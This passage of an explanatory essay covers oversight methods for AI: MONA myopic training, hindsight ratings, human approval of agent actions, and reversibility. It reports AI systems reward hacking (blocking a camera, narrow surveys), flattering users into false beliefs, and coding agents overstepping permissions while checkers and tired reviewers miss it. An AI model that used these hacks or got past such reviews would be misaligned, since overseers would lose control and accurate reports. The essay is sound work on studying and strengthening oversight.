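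They also added random errors to the overseer's foresight. With larger errors, the AI needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, because at a short horizon it relied mostly on the overseer's approval. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. But very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval.

If an overseer has poor foresight, a short horizon may therefore produce an incompetent AI, and a longer one may produce a dishonest AI. The researchers could find the safe range in between because they knew what the hack looked like, but a real overseer would have to guess where that range is.

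In another run, the AI started out always blocking the camera, and training with MONA stopped this. Because the AI was already using the trick, the result can't be explained by MONA merely making the AI less likely to discover it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the rates in the first two rows below from the released data, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples which actions lead to good behaviour.

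| Training | Hacks | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row may partly reflect how seldom that AI does anything useful, which leaves it few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and longer training might bring back competence, hacking or both. For now, the near-perfect result depends on an overseer who already knows the value of every move.

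### How large should a step be?

Under MONA, the overseer judges what happens within a single step, so the length of a step matters a lot. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it stays safely below the length at which the AI could do unacceptable harm in a single step. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation. A weak AI can take fairly long steps, but a strongly superhuman one might need very short ones, and nobody knows how short.

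In a variant of the camera game, the researchers required two or three boxes to block the view, which made the hack harder. The AI could then have a longer horizon without learning to cheat. By the same reasoning, larger steps are safe when hacks are complicated, but an overseer doesn't know how complicated the easiest hack is, so they have to be cautious.

The housing board's monthly steps can vary greatly in size. One proposal could change a single weighting, while another could rewrite the whole allocation policy. A rewrite could contain both the narrow survey and the rules that exploit it, and MONA offers no protection when the whole hack fits inside one step. Limiting each proposal to one rule would help. But if proposals are cut too finely, the value of each fragment depends on what the AI does next, which the board would have to predict. A demolition is a large step however the AI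 divides up the paperwork, so under this advice the AI should not carry one out merely because that month's proposal looked good.

### Where approval falls short

MONA does not rule out single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the AI can write a program that lists the expected answer to each test. A chatbot can earn approval by agreeing with the user. The housing AI can attach a flattering projection to its March proposal. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect and prevent such hacks more easily than multi-step ones, and that overseers should combine MONA with other methods. They call this argument pragmatic, and it is weakest when the AI is a skilled persuader.

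Approval also rules out some excellent actions. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder, and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. A human rater would have given the move a low rating, so an AI trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

Go has an exact definition of winning, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good strategy. Housing policy has no such definition, so when a baffling proposal raises the AI's score, the board may be unable to tell whether the AI has discovered something useful or found a flaw in the score. This also makes it hard to measure how much useful performance is lost under MONA, since the AI would have earned some of the forgone reward by cheating. The paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025,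 on the grounds that people could probably still catch and patch those systems' hacks.

### Is short-sighted training worth the cost?

The paper acknowledges doubts, including those of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who argued in 2020 that myopic training had major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit.

A drawback of approving each action in advance is that the overseer has to predict its results. A speech, for example, is easier to judge after seeing how the audience reacts than from the draft. Ngo thought an overseer might need to be considerably more intelligent than the AI to rate its actions in advance, while ordinary training requires only that someone recognise a good result. A defender can reply that the overseer may take far longer over a decision than the AI does, and may use other AI systems to help. Nobody can wait decades to give a reward, so ordinary training also requires prediction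 for the longest-range effects. Ngo accepted that this is true of any method of giving feedback on plans lasting years or decades.

Ngo's second argument was that a short training horizon need not produce short-sighted thinking. An AI whose ratings depend on long-run effects has every reason to think about long-run effects. Ngo also showed that any approval function *A* has an equivalent ordinary reward *R*:

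*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *A*(*s*, *a*) − γ × max *A*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the next situation, and the last term is the approval of the best action *a*′ available in it. With perfect training, an AI that maximises the long-run total of *R* chooses the same actions as one that maximises *A* one step at a time. If so, any safety must come from the overseer's judgement, not from the short horizon.

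The algebra is right, but it assumes, as Ngo stated, that the AI cannot influence how people or sensors score it. In both experiments above, the AI could influence its score by choosing the tests or blocking the camera, and the horizon made a large difference. The point about thinking still holds, however. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA removes a reward for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that the AI won't attempt it. An AI might pick up goals from another part of its training and pursue them over many steps. It might also take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step looked good anyway, and then need only a short horizon to complete it.

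The third argument, about manipulation, is harder to answer. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that will win the overseer over. To rate the first paragraph properly, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and a sufficiently detailed prediction would contain the propaganda. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but Ngo doubted that feedback based on it could train the AI to do anything difficult. Building a rocket, for example, requires someone to see months ahead why a particular bolt is the right one.

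In the test-writing experiment, the rater checked only that each test was valid and correct, without knowing what program would follow, and the AI still became better at programming. Approval can evidently be useful without predicting the future in detail, at least when people already know what good work looks like at each stage. It is much less certain that they know this for tasks no human has ever done, and MONA's experiments are too small to settle the question.

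### Back to the housing board

MONA does not remove the need for foresight. It confines the AI to plans whose value the overseer can foresee.

That restricts value-laden actions less than it may seem to, because the board can judge part of their merit immediately. If it thinks a disabled applicant should rank above someone who has merely waited longer, it can approve a rule to that effect without a forecast. Judging the rule's other effects takes foresight, which the board can improve with research and advice. MONA lets an overseer commission months of research, or consult professional forecasters, before rating an action during training. The rating must not depend on the actual result, because in one of the paper's experiments hacking returned when approval was based on how things turned out. The board may also mistake an outside forecast for a recommendation, for example when forecasters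 are asked whether the narrow survey will raise satisfaction scores and correctly answer yes.

Suppose the AI can predict that one way of letting flats near a school will keep the school open eight years from now and another will close it, but both look equally good to the board. If the AI can explain the difference, the board can approve the better option, though it has to judge an explanation that the AI had a reason to make persuasive. If the board cannot follow the explanation, it will rate both options the same, and MONA will give the AI no reason to prefer either.

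## Is it better to judge an AI's actions after their results are known?

The housing AI can use a flattering projection to raise the board's rating of its March proposal without improving the rule. By September the board has seen who got homes, so the projection has much less influence, which is the main argument for judging in hindsight.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on chatbots that advise shoppers. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a variation on a common way of training chatbots in which people rate the answers and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. People normally rate the answers when the conversation ends, before they have acted on the advice. In RLHS, they first see how the advice turned out, or a simulation of how it might turn out.

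### How words inflate a rating

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K, a very high screen resolution. One 8K set costs $1,438. Another set costs $1,010, but the product data don't give its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings tells the customer that the cheaper set has 8K, and the customer buys it.

The paper gives a purchase a true score of 1 if it is the cheapest set that meets the requirement, a lower positive score if it meets the requirement at a higher price, and −1 if it doesn't meet it. Buying nothing scores 0. In simplified form, the two ways of valuing the customer's choice are:

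Foresight value = sum over all *s* of *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Hindsight value = sum over all *s* of *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a way the world might be, such as the cheap set having 8K, and *U*(*s*) is how well the customer's choice turns out in that case. The difference is in the probabilities. The customer's probability for *s* after talking to the chatbot is *b*(*s*), while *P*(*s*) comes from a simulator that was not given the conversation.

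Suppose the cheap set has a 20% chance of having 8K. A customer who knows this expects a score of −0.6 from buying it. If the chatbot assures the customer that the set has 8K, the customer expects a score of 1 and leaves a high rating. The hindsight value is −0.6 in both cases, because the chatbot's claims can't change what the simulator produces. The chatbot can earn a better hindsight rating only by steering the customer to a better set.

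The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it put the chance of 8K at 40%, the cheap set would score −0.2, still far worse than the $1,438 set. But at 95%, the cheap set would score higher, and training would teach the chatbot to recommend it. Keeping the conversation out of the simulation stops the chatbot from causing errors there, but training can still exploit errors the simulator already has.

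In training with simulated customers, immediate ratings raised one small chatbot's average satisfaction score to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true score was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, its satisfaction score was lower, at 0.41, but its true score was higher, at 0.18. The simulator in that run was a language model ten times the chatbot's size. When the researchers used the chatbot's own model instead, the true score was still 0.12.

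### What 200 shoppers regretted

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and assigned each of them a shopping task with a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half consulted a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half consulted one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

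| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who approves actions in advance. An overseer who saw only those ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good, yet people who used the first one did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their immediate ratings also did not correlate significantly with the true score. Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot did, so honest advice made even these ratings more informative.

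Liang and colleagues (final version published 2026) also found that the effect carried over to other subjects. On factual questions unrelated to shopping, one model's accuracy was 41% before this training, 38% after training on immediate ratings, and 52% after training on hindsight ratings instead.

These differences are large, but the task is unusually well suited to judging in hindsight. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, including seeing the outcome. It is also easy to check whether a television has 8K, and participants had no reason to argue about whether they should want it. The housing board has to wait longer for outcomes, which are harder to check and more open to disagreement about whether they are desirable.

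### What hindsight misses

Even in the shop, the hindsight-trained chatbot sometimes misled customers. One simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said only the $950 one qualified. The customer bought it, found that the racks did adjust, and had no way of knowing that they could have saved $180.

In hindsight, people can see the result of the choice they made, but not of the choices they passed up. The housing board will see who got homes under a rule that gives three points for each year of waiting, but it won't see who would have got them under a rule the AI never proposed. But the board can run a simulation several times with different rules.

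Hindsight is also reliable only if the experience has not distorted the person's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the chatbot Claude might leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really theirs, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations analysed.

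The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's value judgements or sent messages it had written for them, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Some of the users with false beliefs had ended relationships or lost money, and most went on believing. They judged the results by beliefs the chatbot had helped to form, and the fifth condition for correction rules out such a distorted standard.

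The low ratings from people who acted on advice are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers often identified these cases by signs of regret, and people who regret taking advice seldom rate it highly. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical users. The study also does not show that training on quick ratings makes the problem worse. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard model of human preferences to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of answers that took over the user's judgement barely changed.

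### Should results decide the AI's reward?

The board should use September's figures to decide whether to keep a rule. Researchers disagree about whether the AI's training should also depend on those figures. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it should not, and their MONA method instead trains an AI on advance approval of each step.

An AI that is rewarded for results will learn to do whatever makes the results look good. In March, the AI chose to survey only people still on the waiting list, which leaves out the discouraged applicants its rules drove away. If the board waits until September to rate that choice, it will see satisfaction rise and reinforce both the survey and the rules. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because the AI's choice in March determined what evidence the board would see.

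In one of their experiments, multi-step reward hacking returned when approval for an action depended on the result a frozen AI (one no longer in training) got by finishing the task. Although the AI in training gained nothing from its own later rewards, it still benefited from setting up the frozen AI to produce a good result.

Farquhar and colleagues reply directly to the hindsight proposal. They class flattery as a single-step hack and would rather address it by helping raters see through it. For future systems that are much more capable than people, they consider this approach safer than rewarding outcomes.

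### Six ways to arrive at a rating

A rating can depend on results to varying degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct one, in roughly decreasing order of safety. For the housing board they would work like this:

1. *The board predicts how it would finish the job itself.* It approves a step if the step would help it carry out the rest of the plan. This is very safe, but it limits the AI to plans that the board could complete.

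2. *The board predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on.* The board doesn't need to be able to produce the plan, only to see why the step helps. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their successful experiments used it.

3. *The board asks a better forecaster.* This could be a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. It allows for cleverer plans, but a correct forecast of a high score can conceal a trick.

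4. *The board plays out the rest of the plan, in a simulator or in reality, and rates the step by the result.* The AI can't gain from a trick that the board would never complete. It can gain from nudging the board into completing one unawares.

5. *The AI plays out the rest of the plan in a simulator.* With a perfect simulator, this gives the AI much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. With an imperfect one, the AI at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real city that the simulator leaves out.

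6. *The AI carries out the plan in the real city, and the final result sets the rating.* This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name, with none of MONA's protection.

The shopping method is closest to the fourth, because a person acts on the advice and a simulator supplies the outcome. Here the chatbot is meant to nudge the person, which does little harm as long as the outcome reveals what matters to them. The dishwasher example shows what happens when the outcome doesn't reveal this.

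The order is plausible but mostly untested. The experiments support the second approach and show a version of the fourth failing. Farquhar and colleagues left a full comparison to later work.

### Different errors

The two groups disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because they are worried about different mistakes. The flattering projection works within a single step by changing what the board expects, so it earns a better rating in March but is exposed if the board rates the proposal in September. The narrow survey works across several steps by changing what the board will later measure, so it earns a better rating in September but has no particular advantage in March.

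Neither method was tested on the problem the other addresses, so each succeeded where its main weakness could hardly show. The shopping chatbot's part ends when the customer decides, so it has no later step to prepare for. In the programming task used to test MONA, the rater checked whether tests were correct, and the AI had no chance to persuade the rater.

An overseer who uses a rating for training still has to choose whether it should depend on the consequences of the AI's action. Hindsight seems better when the AI gives one piece of advice, the result is soon clear, and the AI can't influence how anyone measures it. The case for rating in advance is stronger when an AI acts month after month and affects the board's information. The housing AI does this, but it can also write a persuasive projection, so the board needs protection against being misled both before and after the results are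 known.

### What a combined scheme would need

Results could train a forecaster instead of the AI that makes the proposals. The housing AI would submit a rule without arguing for it. A separate forecaster, trained on the results of earlier rules, would predict who gets homes, how long disabled applicants wait and how many people leave the list. The board would rate the proposal after seeing the forecast, and the AI would learn from the rating immediately. Six months later, the actual figures would be used to correct the forecaster but would not count toward the AI's reward.

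Training a forecaster on results is feasible, at least over short periods. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a language model news published before a certain date, asked for the probability of a later event, and rewarded it according to what happened. They trained it on 5,120 such questions and tested it on 293 others from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. It also beat a model seven times its size without this training. However, the model had no influence over the events, whereas the housing AI's proposals help cause the outcomes the forecaster must predict.

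That makes the forecaster's past accuracy a doubtful guide to its future accuracy. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicts how users will respond to a chatbot's answers. It was right about 75% of the time on past conversations, but the paper warns that its accuracy may change when the chatbot's answers change. Likewise, an AI that learns from the forecaster's output will drift towards rules unlike any in the city's records, and some of these rules will score well only because the forecaster is wrong about them. The board would have to keep checking the forecasts on new kinds of rules, ideally by trying a few of the rules on a small scale first.

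The forecast also has to give the reasons behind the headline figure. The board is unlikely to approve the narrow survey if the forecast shows that satisfaction will rise because 2,000 people will give up and leave the list. The board should therefore refuse proposals whose benefits nobody can explain to it, even though it would lose some good ideas that way.

Results can still influence the AI indirectly. If the board retrains or replaces the AI whenever the September figures are poor, it will gradually favour versions whose figures look good. This pressure is much weaker than rewarding every result, but the board should still keep some measurements out of training and use them only as a check. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

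The learned overseer that Heath built for the camera game is the nearest thing to a trial of this arrangement. Heath trained two simple models on moves sampled from past games. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended ending, the other the chance that it would lead to a hack, and the difference between them served as the advance approval. None of the versions Heath tried brought back hacking on a large scale. But even the best version seldom produced the intended behavior, and Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach the AI anything coherent. Most versions also had only one training run.

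Training the second model also required correctly labelled examples of hacks, which Heath could provide because the trick in the camera game is known in advance. The board lacks that advantage. If it didn't recognise the narrow survey as a trick, it would file the survey among the successes, and the forecaster would learn to recommend it.

### Why nobody has tested this over years

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes more reliable as it covers a longer period. If a rating takes in *N* steps after an action, the largest possible error, as a share of everything at stake, is

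γ^(*N* + 1)

where γ is again the discount on later results. For the housing board, suppose that each step is a month and γ is 0.99, which reduces the weight of results by about 11% a year. A rating given after six months could miss up to 93% of what matters, and one given after ten years could still miss 30%. These are worst cases, since early results usually say something about later ones. But the proof offers little comfort when most of the effects come late.

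None of the experiments comes close to such periods. The shoppers waited minutes, MONA's tasks lasted two steps or 50 moves of a game, and the news forecasts covered several weeks at most. The main reason is practical. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice. If each took eight years to resolve, researchers could run them side by side, but they would learn the results only after the AI was obsolete and the city had changed.

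Simulating an action's results avoids the wait for them, but whoever builds the simulator has to know what will happen years later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for complex processes with many stages.

Researchers could in principle check a ten-year simulator without waiting ten years, by building it only from information available in 2016 and comparing its output with what has happened since. This is difficult with current language models because their training data already describes much of that decade. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by using only events decided after their model's training data ended, but this restricts the test to the short time since then.

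## Do human reviewers really examine each step?

Ratings can guide an AI only if the people who give them have looked at what they are rating. Approval in advance and judgement in hindsight both rely on this assumption. The best evidence on whether people do look comes from programming, where AI agents that write and run code ask their users' permission before many actions, so companies can count the approvals and refusals.

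Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, such as running a command. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Approving 97% could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. But many users would evidently rather not be asked. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

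### One dangerous command

To see whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

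The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions in the user's place, stopped 937 of them, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have approved. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's share did not change as sessions went on.

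Anthropic used these numbers to defend a product decision, and the testers had no data of their own to lose. People protecting their own work would probably do better than 13.6%, but how much better is unclear.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

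This comparison is weaker than it looks because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose six in every 1,000 sessions go badly wrong in either mode. If the safety system flags 100 per 1,000 manual sessions and 250 per 1,000 automatic ones, perhaps because it also flags attempts that auto mode blocked, the shares would be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe. Users who choose manual approval may also be doing riskier work.

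People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In another group, a model picked out which actions needed a human decision. It picked out all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved 46% of them.

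Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but few let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The sessions were also short, Yan described every action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many harmless ones, which is closer to what overseers face in practice.

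### Why people stop looking

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. They point partly to approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. After a hundred harmless requests, most people expect the next one to be harmless too.

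For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 programmers and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third reported becoming less careful over time, and the true figure is probably higher, since people rarely admit this unprompted. One interviewee complained that close supervision removes the speed that makes an agent worth using, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

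The volume of requests makes the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to show that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures give a rough illustration. Suppose 100 requests include ten dangerous ones, evenly spread, and a reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous requests in the first half and 5% in the second. The reviewer catches about 1.1 of the ten. If a filter passes on only 20 requests, including nine of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer still stops 17% of those, the reviewer catches about 1.5. Reviewing fewer requests gives slightly more protection, but most of the dangerous ones still get through.

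Fatigue may be only part of the explanation for high approval rates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic usage data suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may have shifted their attention from single requests to the general course of the work, which would be sensible.

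### What the request leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful step if the request doesn't show what makes it harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

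The harm may also lie in the sequence of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

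They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the volunteers could see.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
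| The same facts, assembled into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from assembling the facts could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the assembled facts or the log.

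Context also slows reviewers down, who took about twice as long with either of the fuller displays as with the short description. Twelve decisions at that pace are manageable, but hundreds a day would bring the fatigue back.

### Losing the skill

The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it can't be due to people forgetting how to program. Mitchell and colleagues expect that loss of skill to happen more slowly, and they draw on much older research about automation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris described how operators who only watch a system lose track of its state and find it harder to take over when the system fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported signs that doctors who had worked with AI during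 colonoscopies became worse at the examination without it. That study was observational, so other changes in the clinics may explain part of the decline.

Even people who keep their skills tend to rely on a machine that is usually right. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots erred about 55% of the time when the automated system was wrong, even though they had the information they needed in front of them.

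Nobody has followed the overseers of AI agents for long enough to know whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two cases differ because a search engine returns something for the user to assess, while an agent needs authority to act, and because agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. The evidence from aviation and medicine still gives a reason to preserve overseers' skills deliberately. For example, a few of the housing board's officers could allot some flats each month without seeing the AI's suggestions, then compare the results.

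Careless approval does further damage if the AI learns from it. When a board member approves a proposal without reading it, training reinforces that proposal just as strongly as one the member studied. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and training then makes the AI's summaries more confident and easier to skim. This is reward hacking that exploits the human rater's lapses, and it can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone.

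### How much to review at once

Smaller steps are easier to judge one at a time, but there are more of them, and each contains less of the pattern. Suppose a reviewer who sees a harmful plan whole has a 60% chance of stopping it. If the AI presents the same plan as 20 separate requests, and the reviewer has a chance *p* of objecting to each, the chance of stopping it somewhere is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

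With *p* at 2%, that is only 33%. The reviewer needs a *p* of about 4.5% to do as well as before. The formula also holds only if each request is an independent chance to notice the pattern, but a reviewer who misses it at the fifth request will probably miss it at the sixth.

A board that votes on 12 proposals a year is unlikely to develop approval fatigue. But suppose the city also asks a housing officer to approve every letting the AI proposes, at 40 a week. Each match of household to flat looks reasonable, but over a year the AI places nearly all the families with disabled children on one estate, because that is where the ground-floor flats are. The officer has approved about 2,000 lettings without ever having to consider whether the city wants these families concentrated in one place.

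MONA's developers advise using the longest step that an overseer can judge accurately. The evidence on attention is another reason not to make steps much shorter than that. It suggests reviewing units larger than a single action but much smaller than a ten-year programme, such as a month's lettings on one estate or a group of rule changes with one purpose. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a coherent piece of work before the reviewer examines all the changes together.

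The gap between rejection rates of 39% and 3% fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Plans arrive less often, and before the agent has done the work. People also reject them for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach. That is an advantage for value-laden decisions, because an overseer needs to be able to say that the whole direction is wrong. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting an approach. Otherwise, if an officer refuses a single letting on the crowded estate, the AI may just offer that family the flat next door.

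Approving a plan protects the overseer only if the AI follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Someone or something still has to compare the agent's actions with the plan, and people do badly at such repetitive work.

The board can review several changes together but rate each one separately for training, so that a complete trick doesn't fit inside one larger unit. It is more likely to recognize the narrow survey as part of a trick when it reads the survey alongside April's allocation rules.

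### Leaving the checking to a machine

An automated reviewer does not become less attentive after many requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer in auto mode also has some protection against persuasion, because it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one then reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

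The 89% success rate applies to clearly dangerous commands. On 52 real cases where the agent went too far while trying to help, an earlier version of the checker missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Someone who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

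Results are far worse when nobody has stated the limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checkers of three coding agents, including Claude Code. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions that the user had no right to authorise. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the checker let it delete a colleague's. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action did not appear in the request or in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the rules, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of forbidden actions. In 384 new runs with the rules stated from the start, the agents proposed no forbidden actions.

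So a machine can apply a limit that people have written down. The housing board could use one to check every letting against a rule that no household with a wheelchair user is housed above the ground floor in a building without a lift. A machine could not check whether a ten-year wait should outrank a damp room, because there is no agreed answer to check against. These experiments also don't show that a checker can recognise a letting policy that will empty a school in eight years, because the dangers they tested were visible in the command or in a rule about who owns what.

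Automated checking may also get harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

The board could test its human reviewers as airports test baggage screeners, by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose this for people who review the work of AI agents, and suggest that reviewers who miss too many errors take a break, change duties or retrain. The test works when the planted error is a proposal that breaks the city's own rules, but it cannot measure how well members weigh one fair claim against another, because the staff would first have to decide which claim should win.

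Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but given how its testers performed, human approval alone is not enough. A demolition proposal might come up only twice a year, so the board could give it a whole meeting. Members could visit the block beforehand and see the combined effect of the year's earlier clearances set out on one page.

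## How much does it help if an action can be undone?

A board that spends a whole meeting on a demolition, but has a machine check ordinary lettings, is dividing its attention by reversibility. An action is more reversible if people can restore the previous state more fully, more quickly, and with less money and effort. The reasoning is that mistakes the board can undo need less study in advance. How much less depends on what the board will learn after it acts.

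### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects to learn more later should demand an extra benefit before doing anything irreversible, because doing it gives up the chance to choose differently with that knowledge. That chance has an "option value", even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

Suppose that demolishing a block saves the city £1 million in repairs now. Later the cleared site will bring either a gain of £10 million or a loss of £10 million, with equal chance. In millions, the demolition is worth

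1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 1

A board that compares this with keeping the block for good would go ahead with the demolition. But the board can wait for the answer and demolish only if the news is good. It then forgoes the £1 million, gains £10 million half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth £5 million on average.

Now suppose the city could get the same benefits by emptying and sealing the block, and could reopen it at a cost of £*k* million. If it acts now, it keeps the £1 million, gains £10 million if the news is good and pays £*k* million if the news is bad. Acting now is therefore worth £(6 − 0.5*k*) million, which is better than waiting if *k* is below 2. If *k* is above 2, the city would do better to wait, even though it could still reopen the block.

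The news may also never come. If it arrives with probability *q*, waiting is worth 5*q*, because a board that hears nothing has no reason to demolish. Waiting is then better than demolition only when *q* exceeds 0.2. The table gives the values when reopening costs £1 million.

| Choice | News is certain | 10% chance of news | No news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolish now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
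| Seal the block now | 5.5 | 1.45 | 1 |

Without news, sealing the block is worth no more than demolishing it, because the board could reopen the block but would never learn that it should. Reversibility therefore has value only with informative feedback. The example also assumes that the news arrives before the loss, which favors reversibility.

The board can do all this without predicting whether the news will be good or bad, but it needs a rough idea of how much is at stake, how likely it is to get that news, and how hard it would be to reverse the action.

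### Teaching an AI to keep options open

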